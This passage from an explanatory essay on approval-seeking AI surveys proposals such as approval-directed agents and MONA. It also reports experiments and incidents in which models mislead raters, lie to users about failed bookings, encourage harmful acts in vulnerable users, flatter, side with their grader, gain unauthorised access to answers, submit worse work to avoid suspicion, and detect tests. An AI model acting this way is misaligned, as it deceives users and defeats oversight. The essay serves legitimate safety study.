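E[*J*(*x*, *θ*₁)],

where *x* is the result of its action and *θ*₁ is Hugh's state of mind afterwards, which the action may have changed. Some invented scores show the difference:

| Plan | Hugh's rating of the plan now | Hugh's approval afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Do the work well | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fake the results | 0.1 | 0.9 |
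| Drug Hugh | 0 | 1 |

The approval-directed agent does the work well, and the other AI drugs Hugh. This remains true when Hugh can no longer stop either of them, because his rating of a plan doesn't depend on whether he can prevent it. The agent needs only a basic understanding of Hugh to predict that he would object to being drugged or killed, but a much better one to predict what he would say about a slightly one-sided argument.

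Christiano argues that an approval-seeking AI's mistakes would usually be mild. If the person rating its actions were apathetic and careless, the AI would do careless work, and somebody would soon notice. By contrast, an AI with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the mistake.

Whether the agent avoids risks still depends on how Hugh rates its actions. In one of Christiano's examples, the agent must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and it believes Hugh knows whether the bridge is safe. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back has 0.01, so the agent drives. Christiano suggests that Hugh should penalise excessive caution only slightly. If turning back from a safe bridge earned 0.995, its expected rating would be higher than the 0.99 for driving, so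 the agent would turn back.

The agent acts only when a choice looks good to both it and its overseer, Hugh, so its decisions can be no better than those of the weaker of the two. In chess, it would play the moves that Hugh thought were good, even if it could see better ones. Christiano hopes to reduce this limitation by letting the hypothetical Hugh think for a long time, use powerful computers and consult assistants, including earlier approval-directed agents.

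The agent might also have its own internal goals. For example, a part of it that predicts Hugh's ratings might pursue accurate predictions as a goal. Christiano answered that Hugh could also approve or disapprove of these internal steps, but he wasn't sure this was realistic, and called that probably the most important open question. He also warned about searches that treat candidate agents as black boxes and select them by their behaviour, because an agent that earns approval in tests might not seek it elsewhere. He thought such a search was unlikely to produce a whole AI. Present training isn't quite this kind of search, but it has the same weakness, because developers reward behaviour and have little direct control over what produces it.

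The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes revived the idea in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026). Byrnes thinks that IDA, Christiano's methods for building such agents, wouldn't work well. "Act-based" means that the AI does what its overseer would want it to do now. Byrnes takes two problems from an earlier discussion by Abram Demski. One is that the AI would consider too many plans for a real person to check. Even a person considers several plans a second, so useful AI labour might involve billions or trillions of evaluations. The AI would need a learned imitation of the overseer, and might exploit any difference between the imitation and the person.

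The other problem is capability. If the AI is inventing a new technology and wants to explore an idea its overseer has never heard of, an imitation of the overseer can't judge whether the idea is promising. A commenter suggested rewarding the AI for explaining new concepts until the imitation understood them. That might work for ideas with a short explanation, but it would also reward explanations that merely convinced the imitation.

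### Training on one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action for the rewards that follow it, so a model can learn to do something now that makes a later judgement easier to fool. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", reinforces each step only for that step's own reward:

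*r* = *r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The model can still learn to make long plans, but only from steps the overseer expects to be useful.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a model maximising this sum has no incentive to influence rewards on later steps. It still has an incentive to influence the current step's reward, for instance by misleading the rater about where its action will lead.

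In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. The overseer, another language model, checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests, such as a set that all had the same answer, and then poor programs that passed them. Training with MONA used the same rewards and produced a lower measured score, but the model's programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The model tried the cheat during both kinds of training, but MONA didn't reinforce it.

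A second experiment used made-up loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, although the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone, which the monitor did not detect. It described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical finances, then rejected the English applicant. With MONA, changing the nationality had almost no effect on the decisions.

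In the third experiment, a program had to push one box into a hole on a simple grid monitored by a camera. The camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so a program that blocked the camera could push in two boxes and score twice. Programs that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but a program trained with MONA did not.

The protection disappeared when approval depended on a step's outcome. In a variation of the loan experiment, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish each task and used the result as the approval for the first step. The model again learned to covertly signal nationality through its tone, this time to steer the copy. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a step looks good to the overseer before its outcome is known.

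That conclusion conflicts with one way of making approval better informed. MONA can't prevent flattery, because flattery needs only a single step. Other researchers have proposed showing raters the simulated consequences of an answer before they score it, which would help them see through flattery. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that this kind of hindsight can bring back the longer schemes that MONA removes. They would deal with flattery in other ways, such as giving raters better tools for checking answers.

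MONA would probably also make an AI less capable. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, move 37 of their second game, that top players thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a system trained with MONA would have great difficulty learning such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. They don't recommend the method for present systems, which they consider low-risk enough to monitor in other ways. For a far more capable AI, developers would also have to keep each step too small to do unacceptable harm by itself, and they might not know how small that is.

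*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much less useful an AI may become when its overseer is imperfect. Using data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, it confirmed that the program cheated in 91.5 per cent of cases with ordinary training and in none with MONA and ideal approval. It then replaced the ideal approval with a learned model of it. The best version still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent for the ideal version. This shows that an AI can avoid cheating simply because it has learned to do very little. However, these were small trials in a toy world, and more training might close much of the gap.

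Even perfect step-by-step training does not fully protect people from an AI they can no longer control. MONA removes a reason that training would otherwise give a model to scheme over many steps, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a "character" of its own might still pursue schemes that training never rewarded.

### Pride and shame

People often behave well when nobody is watching. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien* (2025), Byrnes attributes this to a kind of reward inside the brain that he calls Approval Reward. It acts most strongly when someone you are talking to is paying attention to you. You feel good if they seem pleased and bad if they seem displeased, and the same feelings arise when you only imagine what they would think. Byrnes believes this happens thousands of times a day and underlies pride, avoiding blame and seeking status.

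He contrasts this with an owner who presses a reward button whenever he notices his robot following the rules. The robot would come to want its owner to see it following the rules, and would cheat when he wasn't looking. Approval Reward instead responds to a person's own thoughts, so a plan to cheat feels shameful while the person is still considering it.

Byrnes's human example of an approval-directed agent is a man who takes pride in his honesty because someone he admires values honesty. The man would love to have that person's approval, but Byrnes argues that he wouldn't want to get it through a trick, because he imagines his hero being appalled by the trick now, even if it might impress his hero later. People can even live up to what they think Jesus or a cartoon character would want, though they can't manipulate either.

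A little arithmetic shows why this could matter after a takeover. Suppose an AI gains *g* by deceiving people, loses *L* if they discover it, which has probability *p*, and feels shame worth *s* at the thought of doing it. It deceives them only if

*g* > *pL* + *s*.

With *g* = 1, *L* = 10 and no shame (*s* = 0), a 20 per cent chance of discovery deters the AI, but a 1 per cent chance doesn't. If shame rises to *s* = 1.5, the AI stays honest even when discovery is impossible.

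The objection is that shame may depend on the risk of discovery. Byrnes writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that he went back and forth on this for a long time, and he presents it as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. A superintelligent AI might find the idea of being caught absurd and so feel nothing. In the formula, if *s* were 7.5 times *p*, it would be 1.5 at a 20 per cent risk. At a 1 per cent risk it would be only 0.075, and the AI would deceive people.

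The pessimist adds that Approval Reward also makes people want admiration. An AI with that desire could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more than any human ever has. The optimist replies that pride in being honest is a separate desire, which brainwashed admirers wouldn't satisfy. The pessimist doubts that this pride would last without occasional real contact with people who could catch the AI misbehaving, and points out that unchecked power often corrupts people. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, because he held great power in Singapore for about 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. But he is only one leader and never had absolute power, so his case is weak evidence about an AI that had it.

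An AI might also change its own motives. Byrnes points out that an AI with an ordinary goal has a reason to preserve it, because the AI will pursue the goal better if it still wants it. Approval Reward gives an AI no such reason. People are often happy for their desires to change if their friends and heroes would admire the change, and an AI could probably edit itself far more thoroughly than a person can. If it imagined honest people judging each edit, it might become more honest. But the AI might also change whose approval it wants. One commenter asked what would happen if an AI came to seek the approval of its own copies, whose values could then drift away from people's.

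The AI might also fool the part of itself that does the judging. To reward sincerity, developers would need a way to recognise sincere thoughts inside the AI. Training could then favour thoughts that the detector classed as sincere but that still led to the same deceptions. People do something similar when they convince themselves that a convenient lie is kind.

None of this helps unless the AI has Approval Reward. Byrnes thinks language models show some of its effects because they learn from human writing, but he has no firm view on whether those effects would survive in much more powerful models. He expects the most powerful AIs to be built around reinforcement learning instead, and says those would lack Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately add it. Nobody yet knows how to do that, and Byrnes says he has no complete plan for making such an AI safe.

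### Kindness and moral rules

An AI might stay helpful because it cares about people, whether or not they approve of it. Cotra accepts that training could make Alex want to help, and thinks this is more likely than a random goal such as making paperclips. Early in training, before Alex understood its situation, a drive to be helpful would have raised its reward. But so would many other drives, such as curiosity about some part of the world or a desire to finish tasks quickly. Once Alex was playing the training game, its ratings would no longer favour one of these drives over another.

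Another suggestion is that moral rules might stop Alex. Few people are psychopaths, so perhaps few AIs would be willing to harm people on a large scale. Cotra replies that the copies of Alex would be living under the almost total control of a group that didn't share their values, and that ordinary people in that position might well rebel. Alex might have moral rules and still take over, following them by limiting the harm it did. She compares an AI that left people fully in charge to a hostage with Stockholm syndrome.

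The comparison with hostages assumes that Alex has interests that human control frustrates. Captives want to go home, see their families and make their own decisions. An AI that mainly wanted people to think well of it, and to deserve their good opinion, might have much less reason to rebel. Cotra's reply is stronger against the idea that moral rules alone would restrain an AI with other ambitions.

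Pretraining may make kindness more likely than she suggests. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith points out that models learn human concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early, from huge amounts of human writing. Evolution couldn't give humans a direct desire to spread their genes, because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness. An AI already has the concept of honesty when developers begin rewarding honest behaviour, so honesty is more likely to become part of what it wants. Carlsmith also finds it notable how easily fairly basic training has produced good behaviour, including in situations somewhat unlike those in training. He argues that people who treat a model's bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should also count its good behaviour as evidence to the contrary.

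This is compatible with Cotra's claim that ratings don't single out benevolence. If many motives would earn the same ratings, the motives a model has before the ratings begin may determine which ones it ends up with. Carlsmith gives a reason to expect some of those earlier motives to be humanlike. But understanding honesty isn't the same as valuing it, as he acknowledges, and he finds it quite plausible that AI motives are strange underneath.

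Carlsmith hopes more broadly that an AI's motives need not be exactly right. If an AI remade the whole future to suit its values, a small error in those values could ruin that future. A motive to refuse certain actions, such as deceiving people or seizing power, can tolerate more error. It only has to work in the dangerous situations the AI meets, much as a program that sorts cat photographs can be reliable without recognizing cats the way people do. An approval-seeking AI with that kind of motive might still want praise but reject plans to get it by force.

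Even so, an AI with long-term ambitions might find a route to power that its rules didn't cover, and rules learned in training might not hold in unfamiliar situations. Carlsmith, who wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic, calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down power. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that this could work, but hopes people would have to rely on it only briefly.

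### When honest work is the easier way to please

A very capable AI might find it so easy to cure diseases and build houses that it had little reason to pretend it had done so, but this depends on how much effort the alternatives would take. Suppose that curing a patient's bad knee takes 3 units of effort, while keeping her convinced that it doesn't hurt takes 1 unit a year. If she lives for another twenty years, the cure takes much less effort. But altering her brain once so that she never minded the pain would take even less if the AI could do it for 2 units.

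Greater capability doesn't by itself change this order, but it shrinks the difference. If the AI became a thousand times more efficient at everything, the cure would take 0.003 units and the alteration 0.002. Even a slight dislike of altering people, whether from pride, kindness or a concern for informed approval, would then be enough to make the AI choose the cure.

An AI without any such dislike would compare how much approval each option brings, as well as how much effort it takes. If a cured patient gave it 0.9 approval and an altered one gave it 1, it would alter her even if curing her took no effort. An AI with some decent motives is therefore much safer when helping takes little effort, but this does little to restrain an AI that simply wants as much approval as possible.

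Honest service and approval conflict most easily over harms that are delayed or spread thinly across many people, because raters tend to underrate them. Suppose an AI could stop a power station's pollution from shortening thousands of lives by a few weeks each, but only by raising everyone's electricity bill. People would notice the higher bill but not the extra weeks of life, so the AI could keep their approval by leaving the pollution alone, without lying to them. If the AI were capable enough to provide clean electricity at the same price, the conflict would disappear, so greater capability removes some of these cases.

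An AI that cares about approval over a longer period has more reason to prepare for rare disasters. If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, an AI that cares about approval for the next ten years has about a 90 per cent chance of not facing it in that time, and may neglect to prepare. An AI that cares about the next 500 years is almost certain to face it, and will prepare unless it expects to hide the damage or avoid the blame.

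Sometimes people can't tell good work from bad even after they have studied it. Byrnes gives the example of asking an AI for a plan to make superintelligent AI safe. Experts in the field disagree, so some must already believe in plans that wouldn't work. An AI that wanted to please them soon would look for a convincing plan, whether or not it was correct. If it wanted them to be pleased in the long run, Byrnes expects it would take over and brainwash them, because that would work more reliably.

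When people disagree about values, honesty and approval can conflict even if everyone knows the facts. If half a town wants a new road and half wants to keep the woods the road would destroy, no honest decision will please everybody. The AI could please both halves by telling them different things, or by slowly changing what one half wants. The people judging the AI may also be morally wrong. Cotra imagines plantation owners in the American South before the Civil War training a model like Alex. An honest model that opposed slavery would have displeased them, however good it was at growing cotton.

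Bad news is different because the AI can sometimes remove its cause. A doctor has to tell a patient that her illness is incurable, but a more capable AI might cure it. It can't do the same for a novelist whose finished book is dull, or a scientist whose life's work rests on an error. The truth will disappoint them, although many people would want to hear it and would later approve of the AI for telling them. The hardest case is news of the AI's own mistakes, because a more capable AI would make fewer of them but could also hide them more easily.

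## What experiments and incidents show

Researchers can't yet observe an AI that has power over people, but they can observe how existing models behave toward whoever scores them. A model can raise its score by doing better work, by misleading the judge into overrating its work, or by bypassing the judge and targeting the score directly. Which of these it learns depends heavily on how well the judge can check what it has done.

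### Correct answers and convincing ones

Training on approval might make a model better at its task, or only better at convincing people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which. They trained two small language models. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems.

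People would take too long to judge every answer during training, so the researchers used automated substitutes. For the reading task, they used a program trained to imitate people's verdicts on similar arguments. In a separate run, they used one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare answers from two models. For programming, a solution earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests available. This is close to the number people used in a pilot study, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program they checked.

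Real people then judged work from before and after this training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program. They earned more money for correct verdicts. After training, they approved of more of the work, although it was barely more correct:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers people accepted before training | Wrong answers people accepted after training |
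|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitated verdicts | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare mistakes on the same problems.

The reading model already invented evidence before this training, but afterwards its inventions were more believable and its arguments more consistent. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so people had to rely on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set, compared with 58.3 per cent for the earlier model's program.

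When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model gave more correct answers, and its mistakes misled people far less often. Whether this kind of training produced a model that helped its judges or misled them therefore depended on whether the reward was accurate.

These models were much weaker than today's, and the evaluators had little time. They might have caught many of the mistakes if they had spent an hour on each program. The results also don't show that either model wanted approval. A model can pick up a persuasive style simply because it scored well, which would make the style one of Mallen's kludges. Wen and colleagues also looked inside the programming model, using a detector that had recognised deliberately planted misbehaviour in another model almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance.

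### Singling out people who are easy to please

Those two models had no information about the people who would judge them, but a chatbot often has a good deal about its user. AI companies have also become interested in training on ratings from users as well as from paid raters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would learn to use information about its users.

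The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by other language models, which gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations before the next round.

In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and received an error message that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate it poorly if it mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had gone through or to suggest they might not want to travel after all. In another setting, it acted as a therapist to people who were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and who rewarded it for supporting them. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging them to give in to the temptation, despite its earlier safety training.

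Real patients aren't all like this, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most of the simulated users rewarded sound advice, while a minority rewarded encouragement to do harmful things. Background notes described this minority as gullible or too dependent on the therapist. Even when they made up 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could still identify them when the notes didn't describe them as gullible.

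Telling the two groups apart earns more reward than treating everyone the same way, just as selective honesty earns more than consistent honesty in Cotra's argument.

Standard tests for flattery and abusive language mostly failed to detect the problem, and when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model's scores were unchanged. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful advice, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the test scores. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to spot.

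When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning privately, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, though it was often willing to manipulate users for what it called their own benefit. Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about the model's intentions. Its reasoning suggests deliberate manipulation, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always match whatever produced its answer.

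The study's main weakness is that no real people took part. The researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble and decided what the simulated users would reward. The results show what training does if such users exist, and it seems plausible that a few do. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. Training over up to ten steps of conversation was too unstable to make this behaviour noticeably worse, so the experiment doesn't settle whether training over more steps encourages slower manipulation, as the theory of influenceable preferences predicts.

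### The flattering version of ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

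OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated tests generally looked good, and none of the tests OpenAI required for release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because the people who tried the update in small trials seemed to like it. It had used people's approval both to train the model and to check the result, so the check was likely to miss the same faults as the training.

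This incident is weaker evidence about causes than a controlled experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of users, and its account doesn't report a test of the new reward by itself. The flattery was also obvious enough for OpenAI to notice within days. The company might have taken much longer if the model had flattered only a small group of people who liked being flattered, as in the therapy simulation.

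Later work helps explain why developers keep using such ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a program that learned to predict which answers users would react to with "Love". Across ten past updates to a chatbot, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of Love reactions. Love reactions were also correlated with users staying longer. But the program mainly measured how positive an answer sounded, so the researchers recommend combining it with separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

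People may not object to being flattered. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating somebody. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their own lives, people rated the sycophantic answers as better, so training on their ratings would have favoured flattery. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

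A model can mislead people without flattering them. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after training on human feedback. In a marketplace scenario, the training made evaluators more satisfied, but it also made the model use more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead.

Researchers still don't know how much of this behaviour comes from the ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier evidence that some forms of sycophancy grow stronger after training on people's preferences, but notes that researchers had not fully explained how the preferences cause this. Pretraining may also contribute, since human writing contains plenty of flattery.

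### What people reward in real conversations

Most of these studies set up situations in which an AI might benefit from misleading people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead looked for harm in ordinary use. They used an automated tool, designed to protect users' privacy, to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could leave people with false beliefs, with moral judgements that weren't really their own, or acting against their own values.

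The most common kind of severe case, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but even a rate of one in 2,000 would mean 500 such cases in every million conversations. The risk was higher when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. The AI usually contributed by agreeing with what someone already believed, such as that other people were persecuting them, and rarely by making something up.

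In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, however, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a program that scores answers during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes preferred the answer that posed a greater risk to the user's judgement.

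A few users later said what had happened to them. Some regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, because it didn't sound like them. Most of those who had come to believe a conspiracy theory with Claude's encouragement still believed it. The people who regretted their messages might have lowered their ratings if asked again, but the new believers probably wouldn't have. Asking for a second rating later would therefore catch some manipulation but miss the most effective kind.

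The link between risk and approval could have other explanations. People who badly want someone to agree with them may give more thumbs-up, and those who rate conversations may not be typical users. The analysis also mostly measured the potential for harm, because researchers usually can't see what people do after a chat ends.

### Going around the judge

When a program rather than a person scores a model's answers, the model doesn't have to persuade anyone. It can look for whatever the program rewards, even if its users and developers want something else. An early experiment by Denison and colleagues, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), tested whether a model that learned to flatter people might go on to tamper with its own reward. According to Williams and colleagues, the tampering required a carefully designed series of training tasks and was very rare even then.

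Newer evidence is much stronger. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied how far a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work. This is usually hard to measure, because a model that serves its grader behaves the same as one that serves its developers when the grader rewards what the developers want.

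Højmark and colleagues got around this by changing what models believed. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. They then gave both copies the same work. If *f* is a type of behaviour, the measure is

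*R*(grader wants *f*, leadership doesn't) − *R*(leadership wants *f*, grader doesn't),

where *R* is how often the model does *f*. A positive result means that the model tends to side with the grader.

The documents had to describe the preferences of both the grader and the other parties. In early trials, the researchers changed only one party's preference, and models inferred that everyone else shared it, so a model that wrote code in the grader's favourite style might have been trying to please its users. The researchers also avoided telling the models directly what the grader wanted, because a capable model might disbelieve this or suspect a test. To check the method, they trained models to please a particular party, such as users or the grader. On a set of short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified which party each model had been trained to please.

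They then applied it to versions of o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, saved at different points during its reinforcement learning. In one coding task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, and could finish only by breaking the promise. It broke the promise this often:

| Version of o3 | When the grader rewards finishing the task | When the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
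|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version often spelled out this choice in its reasoning. Once the documents about honesty led it to believe that the grader valued honesty, it usually kept its promise, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The documents about finishing the task don't seem to have made it dishonest, since it had been breaking the promise about as often before it saw any.

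In a broader set of 14 coding tests, based on harmless matters of style such as which quotation marks to use, o3 also sided with the grader more as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Its choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points in gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, and 86 points in a version trained to exploit flaws in its tests.

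This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to put its score ahead of the people it works for. But it comes from coding tasks and from versions of o3 that had received no safety training, so it doesn't show how often the released model behaved this way. It also doesn't distinguish Mallen's fitness-seekers from his schemers, which would have very different goals after a takeover.

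Evidence from other models supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which an early form of Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then tried to mislead its judge by submitting a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score might look suspicious. In another report, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

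Cheating may also spread to other behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in which models that learned to exploit flaws in their training tasks also behaved worse in unrelated situations. Telling the models during training that the exploits were allowed reduced this effect but didn't remove it.

OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. They seem to have been trying mainly to understand how an automated scorer worked, not to steal answers, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

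Using automated graders could affect what happens to people after an AI takeover. A model that learns to satisfy a program has less reason to learn to value human approval for its own sake. If it took control, it could keep the program running without keeping anyone alive. A similar concern applies to models trained on simulated users, because a language model's approval earns them as much reward as a person's would. Whether training affects models' values in this way is an open question, and none of these experiments tested it.

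### How persuasive AI already is

A model also needs skill to mislead people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a position on British policy, before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human trying to persuade them. These discussions typically lasted about 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

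The human experts had a lot of help. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics themselves and did about eight hours of paid research, and the best of them won up to £1,000. The AI still changed people's minds more than any group of humans did. The figures are in points on the 100-point scale:

| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
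| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then came back for coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their average shift rose to 9.7 points, still 4.1 points below the AI's in the same experiment, and the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

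Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, human and AI, those who made more claims persuaded people more.

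Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people were hardly any more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when more of the claims were false. Wen and colleagues similarly found that people accept more wrong answers once a model has learned to argue for them well. Raters who can't tell true claims from false ones may reward whichever model makes the most claims.

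In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat. Professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the same charity for years, raised it by about 7 pence. The experiment is at most a weak test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests. But it suggests that people are probably not better than AI at persuasion in general, at least in writing.

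These effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When people made a new decision about donating, four and a half months after the first, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on it. One conversation therefore wouldn't secure someone's approval for long, but an AI that people consulted every day could keep renewing its influence.

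The participants had volunteered for online surveys and were talking to strangers, so the results may not apply to a committee questioning an AI it already distrusts. The researchers also instructed the AI to persuade people, so the experiments measure how well it can persuade when asked. They don't test whether training on approval would lead it to try, which the studies of human feedback address.

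### Staging an opportunity to take over

People stayed in control in all of these studies. No model had the chance to imprison its raters, alter their brains or replace them, or to keep helping people who could no longer stop it. The experiments support Cotra's claim that training on flawed judgements can reward deception, but they don't show which of these things an approval-seeking AI would do if it had the chance.

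Cotra notes that it is hard to test convincingly whether a model would take control. Developers would have to make the model believe that it could, without giving it the chance to do so. A model capable of a takeover would probably be good at checking whether an opportunity was real. If it turned the opportunity down, it might have no motive to take control or might have recognised the test.

Running more tests doesn't solve this. Suppose developers think a model is equally likely to never want control or to take it only when it is 95 per cent sure the opportunity is real. If none of their staged opportunities is that convincing, the model will pass every test either way. After a thousand passes, the developers should still consider the two explanations equally likely.

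Models already recognise some much less dramatic tests. Højmark and colleagues give examples from their work on reward-seeking. One model decided to follow users' wishes because it expected the test's graders to reward that. GPT-5.5 noticed that the researchers had set a grader's preferences against a user's. It treated this as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. Someone looking only at the code would have concluded that both models put users first.

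A test in which a model did seize control would be more informative, but the model might have thought it was playing a game or completing a story. Even then, developers would have good reason not to deploy it.

Changing a model's beliefs by training it on documents might make a test more convincing. Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method could measure other tendencies that models hide when they suspect a test. Developers could, for example, train a model on documents describing a world where nobody can shut it down any more, then see how it treats people who ask it for help. But their models didn't always recall even simple beliefs about coding style while working. A model trained to believe it had defeated humanity would also have to keep believing this despite any evidence to the contrary, including people still giving it orders.

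Even a perfectly convincing test would give evidence only about the model that took it. A model that can't yet alter someone's brain has little reason to consider doing so, but a later model with better technology might. The tested model's motives could also change afterwards, as Mallen expects to happen during deployment. Højmark and colleagues point to a more basic difficulty: a model that cares about its grader's verdict has no verdict to pursue once no grader is present, so its behaviour under supervision gives little idea of what it would do unsupervised.

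## Which outcomes count as permanent disempowerment

An AI that took control to secure approval might kill people, replace them, deceive them, alter them or look after them well. These outcomes would be very different for the people involved, but in any of them, people might lose control of their own future. If they could never get it back, that would count as permanent disempowerment, even if no one had died.

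### Losing power and losing value

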